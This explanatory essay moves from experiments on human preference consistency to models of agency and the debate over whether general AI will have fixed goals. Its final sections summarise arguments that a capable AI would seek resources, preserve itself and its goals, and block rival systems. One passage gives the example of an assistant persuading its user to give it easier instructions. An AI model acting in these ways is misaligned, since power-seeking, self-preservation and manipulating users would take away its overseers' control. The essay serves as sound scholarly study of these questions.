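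Independence is different because some people have a considered reason to break it. In a separate online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. People with high scores on a test of careful reasoning were about as likely to drop the axiom as to change their choices, while those with low scores were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom. This counts against the view that clearer thinking always leads to Savage's conclusion. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that one line of research teaches people by presenting rules in the abstract and the other by confronting them directly, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two.

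In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked students to make hypothetical decisions about a more familiar problem, investing for retirement. After the students saw where their choices conflicted and decided how to reconcile them, their choices were on average more consistent with nearly all the axioms. The students were also more willing to take risks, so a financial adviser who relied on their first answers could underestimate how much risk they would accept after reflection.

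People in the Ohio experiment left more than a third of their conflicts unresolved, and tiredness seems to be part of the reason. In a version where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, people had more conflicts to deal with, and they left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 65% at the last. If being consistent takes work, people can become unwilling to do it within an hour.

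### When inconsistency costs money

A trader gives people a stronger incentive to be consistent than an experimenter with a list of conflicts. Three groups of economists took people who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and traded against them, much as in a money pump. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, collected the results:

- Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found that trading cut the average cost of each reversal by 39% but did not make reversals, which were already uncommon, any rarer.
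- Chu and Chu (1990) counted 39 reversals before they began trading and 5 after at most two trades. With no limit on the number of trades, the count fell from 55 to 1 after three.
- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) saw the rate of reversals fall from 33% to about half that after three rounds, and below 5% after the ninth.

People therefore do not stay money pumps for long when someone is visibly taking their money. In *Rationality Spillovers*, Cherry and colleagues found that people who had faced the trader also became more consistent in a second set of decisions, where nobody was exploiting them. They did so mostly by lowering the prices they named rather than by switching to the other bet. This fits the earlier finding that overpricing the riskier bet accounts for most reversals. It also suggests, but doesn't prove, that many of these people preferred one bet but named prices that didn't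 reflect that preference, since a person with no preference could also learn that naming a high price loses money.

Without a trader, the results are mixed. Arkes and colleagues cite several studies in which repetition and feedback in an auction reduced reversals. But a study by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds with real money, and one by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that market experience removed the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common. Ordinary experience may change people's answers without making those answers consistent with each other.

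Few people ever meet such a trader. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that incoherence harms people. Among 107 articles on circular preferences and money pumps, they found no demonstration of anyone being repeatedly exploited. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four reported tests of whether people who reversed lost anything, and in those four people quickly learned to reduce their losses. On framing, they found only some negotiation experiments in which students' settlements could affect their course grades. Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had left people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought one worth a closer look.

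They also describe studies in which more consistent people did no better. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer. The researchers checked whether each person's probability estimates were consistent with one another and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In an experiment with more than 800 people, those who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who did neither. A person can be perfectly consistent and still earn little, for example by always taking the smallest and safest payment.

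Sometimes consistent choices would get in the way of what a person is trying to do. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket but takes nothing when there is only one. This reversal violates the rule about removing an option, but the guest is following a single policy of not taking the last apple. If an experimenter made him repair his choices by taking it, he would be acting rudely.

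Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency may do harm that hasn't been found, since hardly anyone has looked. Their searches also covered only particular violations, and some of the clearest losses have other causes. The gym members who overpaid lost money because they went less often than they had expected, without the clubs leading them through a cycle of trades. The Dutch households with more consistent decision-makers were wealthier, although the consistency may not have caused the wealth. On this evidence, circular preferences seldom do people much harm in ordinary life, but failing to keep to a plan often does. If people put more effort into keeping to their plans than into ranking lotteries consistently, that seems sensible.

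### Changing the goal to fit the action

Someone who has acted against her goal can restore consistency by changing the goal instead of her behaviour. Leon Festinger generalised this idea in his theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), which holds that people find conflict between their beliefs and their behaviour unpleasant, much like hunger, and act to reduce it. In a standard test, people write an essay arguing for something they oppose. The theory predicts that those who agreed freely will come to oppose it less, because they lack the excuse of having been forced to write it.

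David Vaidis and colleagues tested cognitive dissonance theory on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories in 19 countries for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). Each person wrote an essay. Some wrote against their own view after the experimenter had stressed that they were free to refuse, some wrote against it with little choice, and some freely wrote about something neutral. The first two groups' attitudes afterwards did not differ significantly, although the theory predicts that they should. But people who had argued against their own view ended up closer to the opposing view than people who had written the neutral essay.

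Writing the essay seems to have changed people's minds, perhaps because they persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. The need to justify a free choice does not seem to have been the reason. This result counts against one well-known experimental method, and against the idea that people try to restore consistency every time they freely act against their attitudes. People may still sometimes adjust their goals to fit their conduct. For example, after a month of distracted mornings, Ana may decide that she never much wanted to write a novel.

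A new goal of this kind makes her consistent again by the usual tests. Whether it's an improvement depends on whether she has learned something about herself or only found an excuse, and we can't tell which from the consistency of her later choices.

### Why the work may never end

Someone who repaired every conflict she noticed would still not be finished, partly because there are too many combinations of beliefs to check. Arkes and colleagues point out that comparing *n* beliefs in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for 1,000 beliefs. Checking pairs would also miss some conflicts, because three beliefs can conflict when no two of them do, as with Ana's three preferences about coffee. Testing *n* independent statements with a full truth table takes 2ⁿ lines. Christopher Cherniak calculated that for only 138 statements, a computer that checked each line in the time light takes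 to cross a proton would need more than 20 billion years. People can use much better methods than truth tables, but they still can't check every combination of their beliefs.

Learning also creates new conflicts. The participant in the LessWrong exchange who thought that coherence takes continuous work gave the example of a small child whose parents say that hurting people is bad. The rule works well for years. Then the child learns that dentists hurt people to help them, and that a kind lie can do more harm than a painful truth. The rule relied on a simple idea of hurting, and the child now has to decide which part of that idea mattered. The parents could not have avoided the problem by teaching the full theory at the start, because a four-year-old could not have understood it.

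Peter de Blanc stated the problem mathematically in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc considers an agent with a model of the world, made up of possible states and the probabilities of moving between them, and a utility function that gives each state a number. The agent then finds a better model with different states. Its utility function isn't defined for the new states, so the agent has to translate the function before using it to make choices.

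Suppose a man wants to be healthy and thinks that he must be either well, with a utility of 1, or ill, with a utility of 0. A doctor tells him about high blood pressure, which often has no symptoms but makes a stroke more likely. He now has three states to consider, and his old utility function covers only two of them. De Blanc's proposal is to match each new state to a mixture of old ones, and to choose the matching that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. The new utility of a state s′ is then

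u_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) × u_old(s)

where φ(s | s′) is the share of the old state s in the mixture that stands for s′. If high blood pressure behaves like a mixture of 60% "well" and 40% "ill", because people who have it often stay well but fall ill more than others do, its utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

This gives the man a goal he can act on again, and it uses only information he already has. But the matching depends on how the states behave, not on why he cared about them. If he wanted to be healthy in order to feel good, having high blood pressure today is as good as being well, though it makes tomorrow worse. If he wanted a sound body, he has already lost part of what he wanted. While he believed feeling good and having a sound body went together, he had no reason to choose between them, and his old goal may not determine which one he wanted. In that case he has to construct a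 preference, much as Slovic's subjects did when they priced an unfamiliar bet.

So a person who is perfectly consistent and makes no mistakes can still have to restate a goal after learning something true. This happens only when the new knowledge splits or eliminates the categories she used to state the goal. If Ana learns that the road is closed, for example, she changes her route but not her goal. Nobody seems to have measured how often people learn things that force them to restate their goals.

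### A finding and an ideal

Calling coherence an achievement implies that people bring it about and that it is good that they do. Neither is true of every kind of coherence. The nematodes whose choices satisfied GARP did not work at being consistent, and much human consistency may be similar. A person who has always preferred tea to coffee, for example, makes no effort to keep that preference. Keeping a plan despite temptation is more often an achievement, and so is restating a goal after learning that it rested on a mistake.

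Coherence is a less compelling ideal than Savage hoped. People who considered his argument and Allais's with money at stake disagreed about which to follow, and Sen's polite guest has made no mistake. Wanting to be consistent also doesn't help a person decide which of two conflicting choices to give up. Bratman's and Ainslie's reasons for keeping to a plan are more persuasive because they are based on things the person already wants, such as a finished draft.

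The ideal can still help cause the behaviour. In the Ohio experiment, people who had adopted an axiom broke it in 30% of their choices, compared with 24% for people who had declined it, a difference that could easily have been chance. Wanting to follow the rule had not made anyone more consistent. But once Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people the rule and their choices on the same screen, those who had wanted to follow an axiom changed their choices in nearly half of the conflicts. Ana's wish to be someone who keeps her plans may help her just as little at twenty past nine, unless something reminds her of the plan when she sees the phone, such as a note saying "noon" stuck to the screen.

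## Describing an agent that has no single goal

Describing an agent by its goal takes fewer words than listing its habits and impulses, because a goal covers situations that the list would have to cover one at a time. A participant in the LessWrong exchange suspected this brevity is partly why researchers assume an AI will be coherent.

Having a goal is only part of what makes something an agent. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities that an agent can have to different degrees, including representing its surroundings, planning and learning from surprises. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle. Chai and Railton add that people and other natural agents revise their final goals as well as their plans, and that agents with more built-in responses are less able to adapt.

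Bales recommends using several kinds of model for advanced AI instead of relying on expected utility alone, and the same advice applies to modelling people. But an observer has to be able to specify whatever replaces the goal before seeing what the agent does. Otherwise the model will fit any behaviour, as the utility function for the twitching creature does.

### Optimising with noise

The smallest change to the standard model keeps the utility function but lets the agent make mistakes. AI researchers mostly use a version called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics, in which better options are exponentially likelier:

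P(a) = exp(b × EU(a)) / Σ exp(b × EU(a′))

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of option a, the sum covers all the available options, and b measures how reliably the agent picks the better ones. If b is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as b grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best option. Before Ana's phone buzzed, the expected utility was 10 for writing and 7.8 for reading her messages. With b at 0.5, she would write on about 75% of such occasions, and with b at 2, on almost 99%.

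Researchers also use the formula in reverse, to infer what people want from what they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how they apply it to people's actions and to their comparisons between options, which developers use to train language models. If Ana picks up her phone nine times out of ten and b is 1, the formula implies that reading messages is worth about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) more to her than writing.

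This inference is reasonable if mistakes are random, but the formula can't produce a systematic reversal. Suppose a person chooses fruit with probability *p*, both when she plans her snack and when she takes it. The chance that she plans to have fruit and then takes something else is *p*(1 − *p*), the same as the chance that she does the reverse. So if utilities and b stay the same from one week to the next, about as many people should switch to fruit as away from it, whatever their tastes. In the Amsterdam experiment, about 70 employees switched away from fruit and about 5 switched to it.

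Preference reversals cause the same problem. People who show them choose the safer bet but name a higher price for the riskier one. A single utility function can't rank the bets both ways, and adding noise doesn't change its ranking. The formula also implies that the relative chance of choosing either of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Sen's polite guest, who takes an apple only if another one remains, breaks this rule every time.

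An observer who assumes that all mistakes are noise will therefore interpret a regular lapse as a preference. The more often Ana picks up her phone, the surer the observer becomes that she cares more about messages than about her book. Researchers can add known biases, such as present bias, to the model and estimate them together with the person's preferences. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, such a model depends on what psychologists have discovered so far, and a bias it leaves out can lead to wrong conclusions about what people want.

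### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), an essay by an AI researcher, models an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, instead of giving the agent a single one. The agent makes a change only if no subagent objects.

Suppose Ana has one subagent that cares about her book and another that cares about company, and can work in four places:

| Place | Utility for the book subagent | Utility for the company subagent |
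|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 |
| Library | 2 | 1 |
| Shared office | 3 | 2 |
| Café | 1 | 3 |

One morning, friends invite her to the library, then the café, then the office. Both subagents gain from the library, so she goes. The book subagent vetoes the café, but both approve the office, where she spends the rest of the morning. The next day, the invitation to the café comes first. She goes there, and the company subagent vetoes the library and the office.

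No single ranking explains both mornings, because she refused to move from the library to the café and from the café to the office, yet willingly moved from the library to the office. But nobody can use her as a money pump, because a series of moves that never lowers either subagent's utility can't bring her back to where she started with less of something they value.

Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. The missing preference between the library and the café resembles the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, except that the committee has a definite rule for such cases and keeps what it has. The model therefore predicts that people will often stick with the status quo, and that the option they end up with will depend on the path they took to it. Wentworth suggests that human behaviour approximates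 such a committee in most situations, and would bet that a full scan of a brain would look more like several negotiating optimisers than one.

To cover other kinds of path-dependence, Wentworth adds hidden states. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The model treats "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. But if a modeller can split states by anything in the past, no state ever recurs and every sequence of choices fits the model. A reader asked about an agent that goes round a cycle once, notices and stops. Wentworth answered that the agent's full state, including whatever detected the cycle, had never returned to where it began. The model is therefore testable only if the modeller specifies the hidden states beforehand.

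Even then, a committee with vetoes is too steady to describe impulsive behaviour. Once Ana is writing, her book subagent should veto picking up the phone, and she should write until noon. If the employees in Amsterdam had a subagent that cared about health, it should have stopped them from switching away from fruit. The essay also covers only outcomes that are certain, and calls the extension to uncertain ones "a wide-open problem", so it can't yet explain how people choose between bets.

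Wentworth later abandoned part of the argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with a colleague, argues that a committee with vetoes has a reason to turn itself into a single utility maximiser. Its example uses pizza toppings, but Ana's places to work have the same structure. Both of her subagents prefer the office to the library, yet the order of invitations sometimes leaves her in the library. Suppose they make a bargain:

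- On ten mornings when she would have stayed in the library, the book subagent lets her go to the café.
- On ten mornings when she would have stayed in the café, the company subagent lets her go to the office.

She spends as many mornings in the café as before, but ten more in the office and ten fewer in the library, and each subagent has gained 10 units of utility. In the general version, the subagents lift their vetoes at random, with probabilities that keep the number of café mornings unchanged. They can keep making such bargains until a single utility function fits the agent's preferences.

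The essay presents this as a sketch and lists several gaps. For example, the subagents may disagree about which offers are likely, and then no bargain may suit them both. Something must also hold them to the bargain. Evolution or a designer could build in that commitment, and a machine that can rewrite itself might do the same. Ana has to rely on something like Ainslie's personal rules, which a single lapse can weaken. A committee may therefore remain a good description of her even if it would not last in a machine.

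### Drives that depend on context

Shard theory better explains why seeing a phone changes what Ana does. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022, when Turner worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes human values as "shards", which are learned influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts later push the person towards similar actions in similar situations.

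One could model this numerically by letting the context set each shard's strength and having the strongest shard determine what Ana does. When the phone is in the kitchen, the writing shard might have a strength of 3 and the messages shard a strength of 1. When the phone is on her desk, the messages shard rises to 4 while the writing shard stays at 3. With no noise or vetoes in the model, she picks up the phone whenever it is on her desk and writes whenever it is not.

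A single utility function could still fit this behaviour if it gave different values to the same action in different contexts, just as one ranking can cover gifts to a mother and gifts to a stranger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a difference an observer could look for between an agent with one utility function for all contexts and an agent that ranks options only within each context. The first has a reason to seek out the contexts in which it scores highest. For example, an AI assistant might persuade its user to give it easier instructions. The second has no such reason, because it never compares contexts. By this test, Ana does more than rank options within each context, since she sometimes puts her phone in the kitchen before she starts. Shard theory can allow for this if one shard steers her away from situations that would activate another.

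Some of the best evidence for drives of this kind comes from a small artificial neural network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner also worked on, examined how this network behaved when the cheese was moved. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. The researchers then put it elsewhere and studied about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in each maze predicted its destination with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

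The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's decisions even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. An agent that wanted both things and disliked long walks might also decide by distance, but only the number of steps affects how long a walk takes. The effect of straight-line distance therefore suggests that the cheese's closeness in the picture of the maze activated the agent's pursuit of it.

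Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers) in one layer of the network tracked where the cheese was. When they replaced these channels' numbers with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often drew the network towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese was more effective, so the researchers had probably not found everything that makes the network seek it.

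The experiment shows that training with rewards can produce an agent with several goals that depend on context, but it doesn't show that people learn their values this way. *Shard Theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares the theory with research on the human brain. It finds that the theory fits well with conditioning, in which people and animals learn to respond to cues that came before a reward. But it argues that the theory neglects the brain's ability to direct attention according to a current aim, such as following a lecture. People also get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from what others say or do. Someone who has never finished a book, for example, can't have learned to want to finish one by being rewarded for it. The essay adds that a dog with the same experiences as a person would probably end up with quite different values, so the brain's built-in structure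 must matter too.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, propose that artificial agents need a drive towards coherence as well as a drive to maximise reward. They use the word unusually, to mean a good fit between an agent and its surroundings rather than consistency among its preferences. Ana's habit of putting her phone in the kitchen also illustrates this kind of coherence. Their own examples include tidying a workspace before starting work, and a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as others rely on memory. Such actions bring no immediate reward, so an agent that learns only from reward may struggle to discover them. The proposal is conceptual, with a sketch of the mathematics but no experiment.

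### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal

All these models try to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine what an agent wants. They split an agent into a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A planner and reward function fit the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π lists what the agent does in every situation.

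Suppose that Ana always picks up her phone when it is in view and writes when it is not. At least five descriptions fit:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does, which has a reward of 1, while anything else has 0 | She always takes the action with the highest reward |
| The reverse, so that what she does has a reward of −1 and anything else has 0 | She always takes the action with the lowest reward |
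| Nothing, because every action has a reward of 0 | She follows a fixed list of responses |
| A finished book | She plans sensibly but gives in to visible distractions |
| An unfinished book | She treats every reward as its opposite, then chooses as in the row above |

More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what Ana would do in every situation. Any reward function fits her behaviour if we choose the planner to match. An AI trying to help her needs to know which reward function is right, because it should hide her phone if she wants a finished book but delete her draft if she wants an unfinished one.

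Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Take any pair that fits Ana. A few lines of code can run its planner on its reward function to get her behaviour, and a few more can turn that behaviour into any of the first three descriptions in the table. So for each of those three,

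K(description) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

where K is the length of the shortest program and c is a small constant. The first three descriptions are therefore always among the simplest. Likewise, reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra lines, so simplicity can't distinguish wanting a finished book from wanting an unfinished one. (The proof assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible description happened to be the shortest.)

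Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible description is longer than the first three. It has to specify how strong each of Ana's biases is and which of her actions count as mistakes. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, as Slovic and Tversky's students did over Savage's axiom.

The shortest program for Ana's behaviour might contain a planner and a goal that an observer could identify, but anyone who expects this is assuming that Ana has such a goal, which is the point in dispute. If her behaviour comes from drives that depend on context, the program may have no part that corresponds to a single goal.

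We can still predict behaviour despite this result, because all five descriptions make the same predictions. A follow-up essay, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, therefore distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which is used to predict behaviour, from working out someone's preferences in order to satisfy them.

To do that, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Ana's annoyance at ten o'clock suggests that she wanted to keep writing only if we assume that people are usually annoyed when they don't get what they want. Her saying that she wants to finish the book is just more behaviour unless we assume that people mostly mean what they say. Because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people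 must share such assumptions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming resource rationality, the idea that people make reasonable use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. The assumption makes the perverse descriptions of Ana less plausible, since it makes little sense to work hard at getting the worst result. It also gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought. But it may not explain every mistake. The students who reversed their preferences after long individual instruction were not obviously saving effort.

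### Reasons and norms instead of fixed preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether preferences are the right thing to look for. Many AI systems assume that a person's total utility is the sum of the rewards at each moment:

U = Σ R(s, a)

where s is the situation at a given moment and a is what the person does in it. Suppose Ana rings her editor on Friday because she promised to on Monday. This formula can give her credit for keeping her word only if the description of Friday's situation includes Monday's promise. A utility function over whole histories can include promises, but it can also fit any behaviour at all.

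Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages instead of using fixed preferences. Their example is a person deciding whether to stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

1. **Evaluate.** The person judges the options by each of her values separately. Staying is better for freedom, and moving is better for security.
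2. **Commensurate.** She weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can in the circumstances. She may be unable to rank the two countries.
3. **Decide.** She acts on whatever ranking she has, including its gaps.

On this account, people construct their preferences from values that may last much longer than the preferences themselves. This gives an observer some basis for predicting what a person will think of an unfamiliar option. If Ana cares about honesty, we can guess how she would react to an offer to put her name on someone else's novel, even if none of her past choices resembled it. But the proposal is an untested research programme, and it does not specify how the weights on these values change with the circumstances, or what people choose when they can't rank their options. Observers would also need to identify the values people use, which is difficult because people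 can't always report what influenced them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and recommend that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, rather than try to satisfy its user's preferences. Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant at 9:00 to keep her phone locked until noon, then asks it at 9:20 to unlock the phone. An assistant whose job is to satisfy her preferences must first decide which request counts. Standards for a good assistant could settle this directly, for example with a rule that the earlier request holds unless there is an emergency.

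These standards would be normative assumptions too, but people could state them openly and argue about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, and expect different systems to need different standards. For example, a tutor's software might reasonably keep a pupil's phone locked in a case where a general assistant should unlock it.

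## Whether general AI should be expected to have a fixed goal

People are the clearest case of general intelligence, and they have no fixed goal. They look like a counterexample to the assumption, made in many forecasts about advanced AI, that a capable enough system will end up with one goal and keep it. If that assumption were right, an assistant that keeps to agreed standards for its role, and has no single goal that it pursues everywhere, would be at most a temporary stage.

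### What the human case proves

The argument has three steps:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. People do not have a fixed goal.
3. So something can be generally intelligent without having a fixed goal.

The evidence for step 2 is good. Most of the Amsterdam employees who planned to eat fruit took something else a week later, and even a perfectly consistent person may have to restate a goal after learning something new. Step 2 is compatible with a great deal of coherence, since people can still coordinate hundreds of tasks to build a bridge.

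Step 3 concerns only what is possible. The human eye shows that an eye can see well despite having a blind spot, but octopus eyes and cameras have no blind spot. All human brains also share one evolutionary history, so eight billion people are closer to one example than to eight billion independent ones.

That example may be unrepresentative, too. A commenter under *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argued that a species like ours can build a coherent agent far more quickly than it can evolve into one. If so, any species that has just become able to build AI will itself be incoherent, whatever later minds are like.

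The human case tells us more about machines if the things that keep people from having a fixed goal also affect machines. Some do and some do not:

| What keeps people from having a fixed goal | Whether it affects an AI that learns by current methods |
|---|---|
| Rewards strengthen many separate tendencies, which different settings bring out | Probably, as with the network that sought both the cheese and the corner of the maze |
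| New knowledge can break up the categories a person used to state a goal | Yes, as it would affect anything that learns |
| Hunger and tiredness change what people want | Not directly |
| People can't simply decide to find a temptation less tempting | Less, because developers can retrain an AI, and an AI may one day retrain itself |

The comparison therefore gives some reason to expect an AI's motives to be untidy at the end of training, but less reason to expect them to stay that way.

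### Why training might not produce a fixed goal

The blogger nostalgebraist questioned the standard forecast of general AI in a LessWrong post, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022). In that forecast, an AI has many abilities, such as playing chess, proving theorems and guessing what people are thinking. An outer layer with one unchanging final goal controls which ability the AI uses and when. nostalgebraist calls such an AI a "wrapper-mind" and asks why training should produce the outer layer.

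A fixed goal does not explain an AI's abilities. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips still needs a chess routine to win at chess. Training strengthens whatever raises the AI's score, and if the tasks are chess games and proofs, the routines for playing chess and writing proofs already raise it. An AI with many abilities does need some way to choose among them, but it could choose based on its latest instruction, which changes from task to task.

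*Contra “Strong Coherence”* generalises the objection. An agent is strongly coherent if it always takes, at least approximately, the action with the highest expected utility, and its utility function, which represents its final goals, never changes.

The essay's main evidence against expecting such agents comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants. A mind whose only goal was to have descendants would have treated fear, play and friendship as means to that end, but people and other mammals seem to value these things for themselves. On this account, selection gave animals tendencies that had led to reproductive success, without making that success their goal. Training should likewise give an AI tendencies that succeeded in training, without making success its goal. The essay presents all this as speculation, with low confidence.

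Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draws a different lesson from the same facts in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. People want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. Soares takes this to show that an AI may come to want something other than what its developers trained it to do, but that it would still want things, in the sense that it would keep steering towards them despite obstacles. Evolution is therefore good evidence that an AI will not adopt its training target as a final goal, but weaker evidence that it will have no fixed goal.

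A commenter suggested a position between the two, in which an AI's context-dependent drives may gradually stop conflicting without ever merging. Such an AI would fix the inconsistencies it noticed and cared about, but it would not turn itself into a maximiser of one utility function, because that would mean giving up things it already valued. In the same discussion, the essay's author asked an opponent whether they would take a pill that made them maximise one simple utility function, which anyone who values friends, music and sleep has a reason to refuse.

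Another LessWrong contributor doubts that developers will make AI more coherent by making it more capable, because people pursue the two so differently. To get more done in the world, people earn money, befriend the powerful and take courses. When they want to become more coherent, they go on long walks to think about what they have really wanted, or try unfamiliar things to see whether they like them. Capability comes mostly from knowledge of the world, while coherence requires a mind to know and change itself, and a mind with limited time has to divide it between the two. People and language models also pick up many conflicting learned responses long before they can reflect on them, and some people spend their whole lives trying to sort theirs out.

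The contributor admits that this argument is not conclusive. Many people take courses and seek powerful friends without getting anywhere, and one reply was that such actions count as ability only when they work. Coherence may partly explain why some people succeed, since someone who changed her business plan every week would sell little, even if she learned a lot. But this is coherence within one project, and a person could run a business well without wanting the same things at home.

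### Resources, survival and keeping a goal

Forecasters care whether an AI has a fixed goal partly because, if it does, they think they could predict much of its behaviour without knowing the goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, most goals give an agent reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and its own survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thesis in *Superintelligence* (2014).

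*Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), states a strong version of the argument. It argues that an AI far more capable than people would want all the universe's resources, because any goal without an upper limit benefits from more of them. Such an AI would also want to stop people from building rivals, and to survive even without a survival instinct, since its goals would probably go unachieved if it did not survive.

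In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to test how far such claims hold for an agent whose desires are picked at random. Gallow found that the agent would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, keep more options open and preserve its own desires, but found no tendency towards the rest of Bostrom's list, which includes gathering resources. Gallow concluded that these tendencies at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

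The tendency to preserve desires matters most here, because it would keep a goal fixed once an agent had one. But in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their desires. Suppose that at ten o'clock Ana stops wanting to finish her novel. Before ten, she has the goal and hasn't abandoned it. After ten, she no longer has the goal, so she can't be failing to pursue it. She therefore never neglects a means to a goal she has at the time.

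This seems right about what rationality requires, but it is less conclusive about what an agent will do. At nine, Ana may foresee that she will lose interest in the novel. Keeping herself interested would be one way to get it finished, and she may do that even if nothing obliges her to.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that the thesis has weaker and stronger versions but argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong one, in which AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad also argues that none of the leading defences establishes a strong version. An AI that prefers to keep its options open might ask for a larger computing budget without trying to take over a government.

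Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise in the field, goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* and recommends dropping the idea. Arepo argues that writers have used the term too loosely to yield clear predictions, and that sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence have a poor record. Arepo thinks that even the most charitable reading of the term describes AI behaviour badly. The complaint about vagueness is fair to much informal writing but not to Gallow's version, which is precise enough to be partly wrong. The poor record of predictions made without evidence is a reason to start out doubtful, but specific evidence about AI systems could outweigh it.

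These criticisms concern what an AI with a goal would do. Whether training would produce an AI with a fixed goal is a separate question.

### How training and competition might create one

*Agency and Coherence*, another LessWrong essay, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer to nostalgebraist's question. Suppose an AI trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. It has lost an apple. If apples count towards its score, training will change whichever habit caused the loss. Yudkowsky argues that as training removes more of this waste, the AI's separate habits come to fit together as if they shared one utility function, at least roughly.

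The mathematics of exchange rates shows how local repairs can have this effect. Let r(A, B) be the number of units of B that the AI treats as equal in value to one unit of A. In Yudkowsky's example, it gets 0.4 oranges for each apple and 2 apples for each orange, so a round trip leaves it with 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of what it had. Now suppose training has corrected the rates so that every round trip, through any number of goods, multiplies out to exactly 1. Then each good has a single price *p* such that

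r(A, B) = p(A) / p(B)

No part of the AI has to store these prices or check them all. Yudkowsky compares this to a long calculation, which gives a true answer if each step is correct, although nobody can check the answer against every number.

The argument is limited because training removes only waste that lowers the score in situations that come up during training. If an AI practises chess on some occasions and proofs on others, and never has to give up one for the other, nothing forces it to settle how much of one is worth giving up for the other. An AI could also make consistent trade-offs without having a single purpose, as the woman with the novel, the choir and the garden does.

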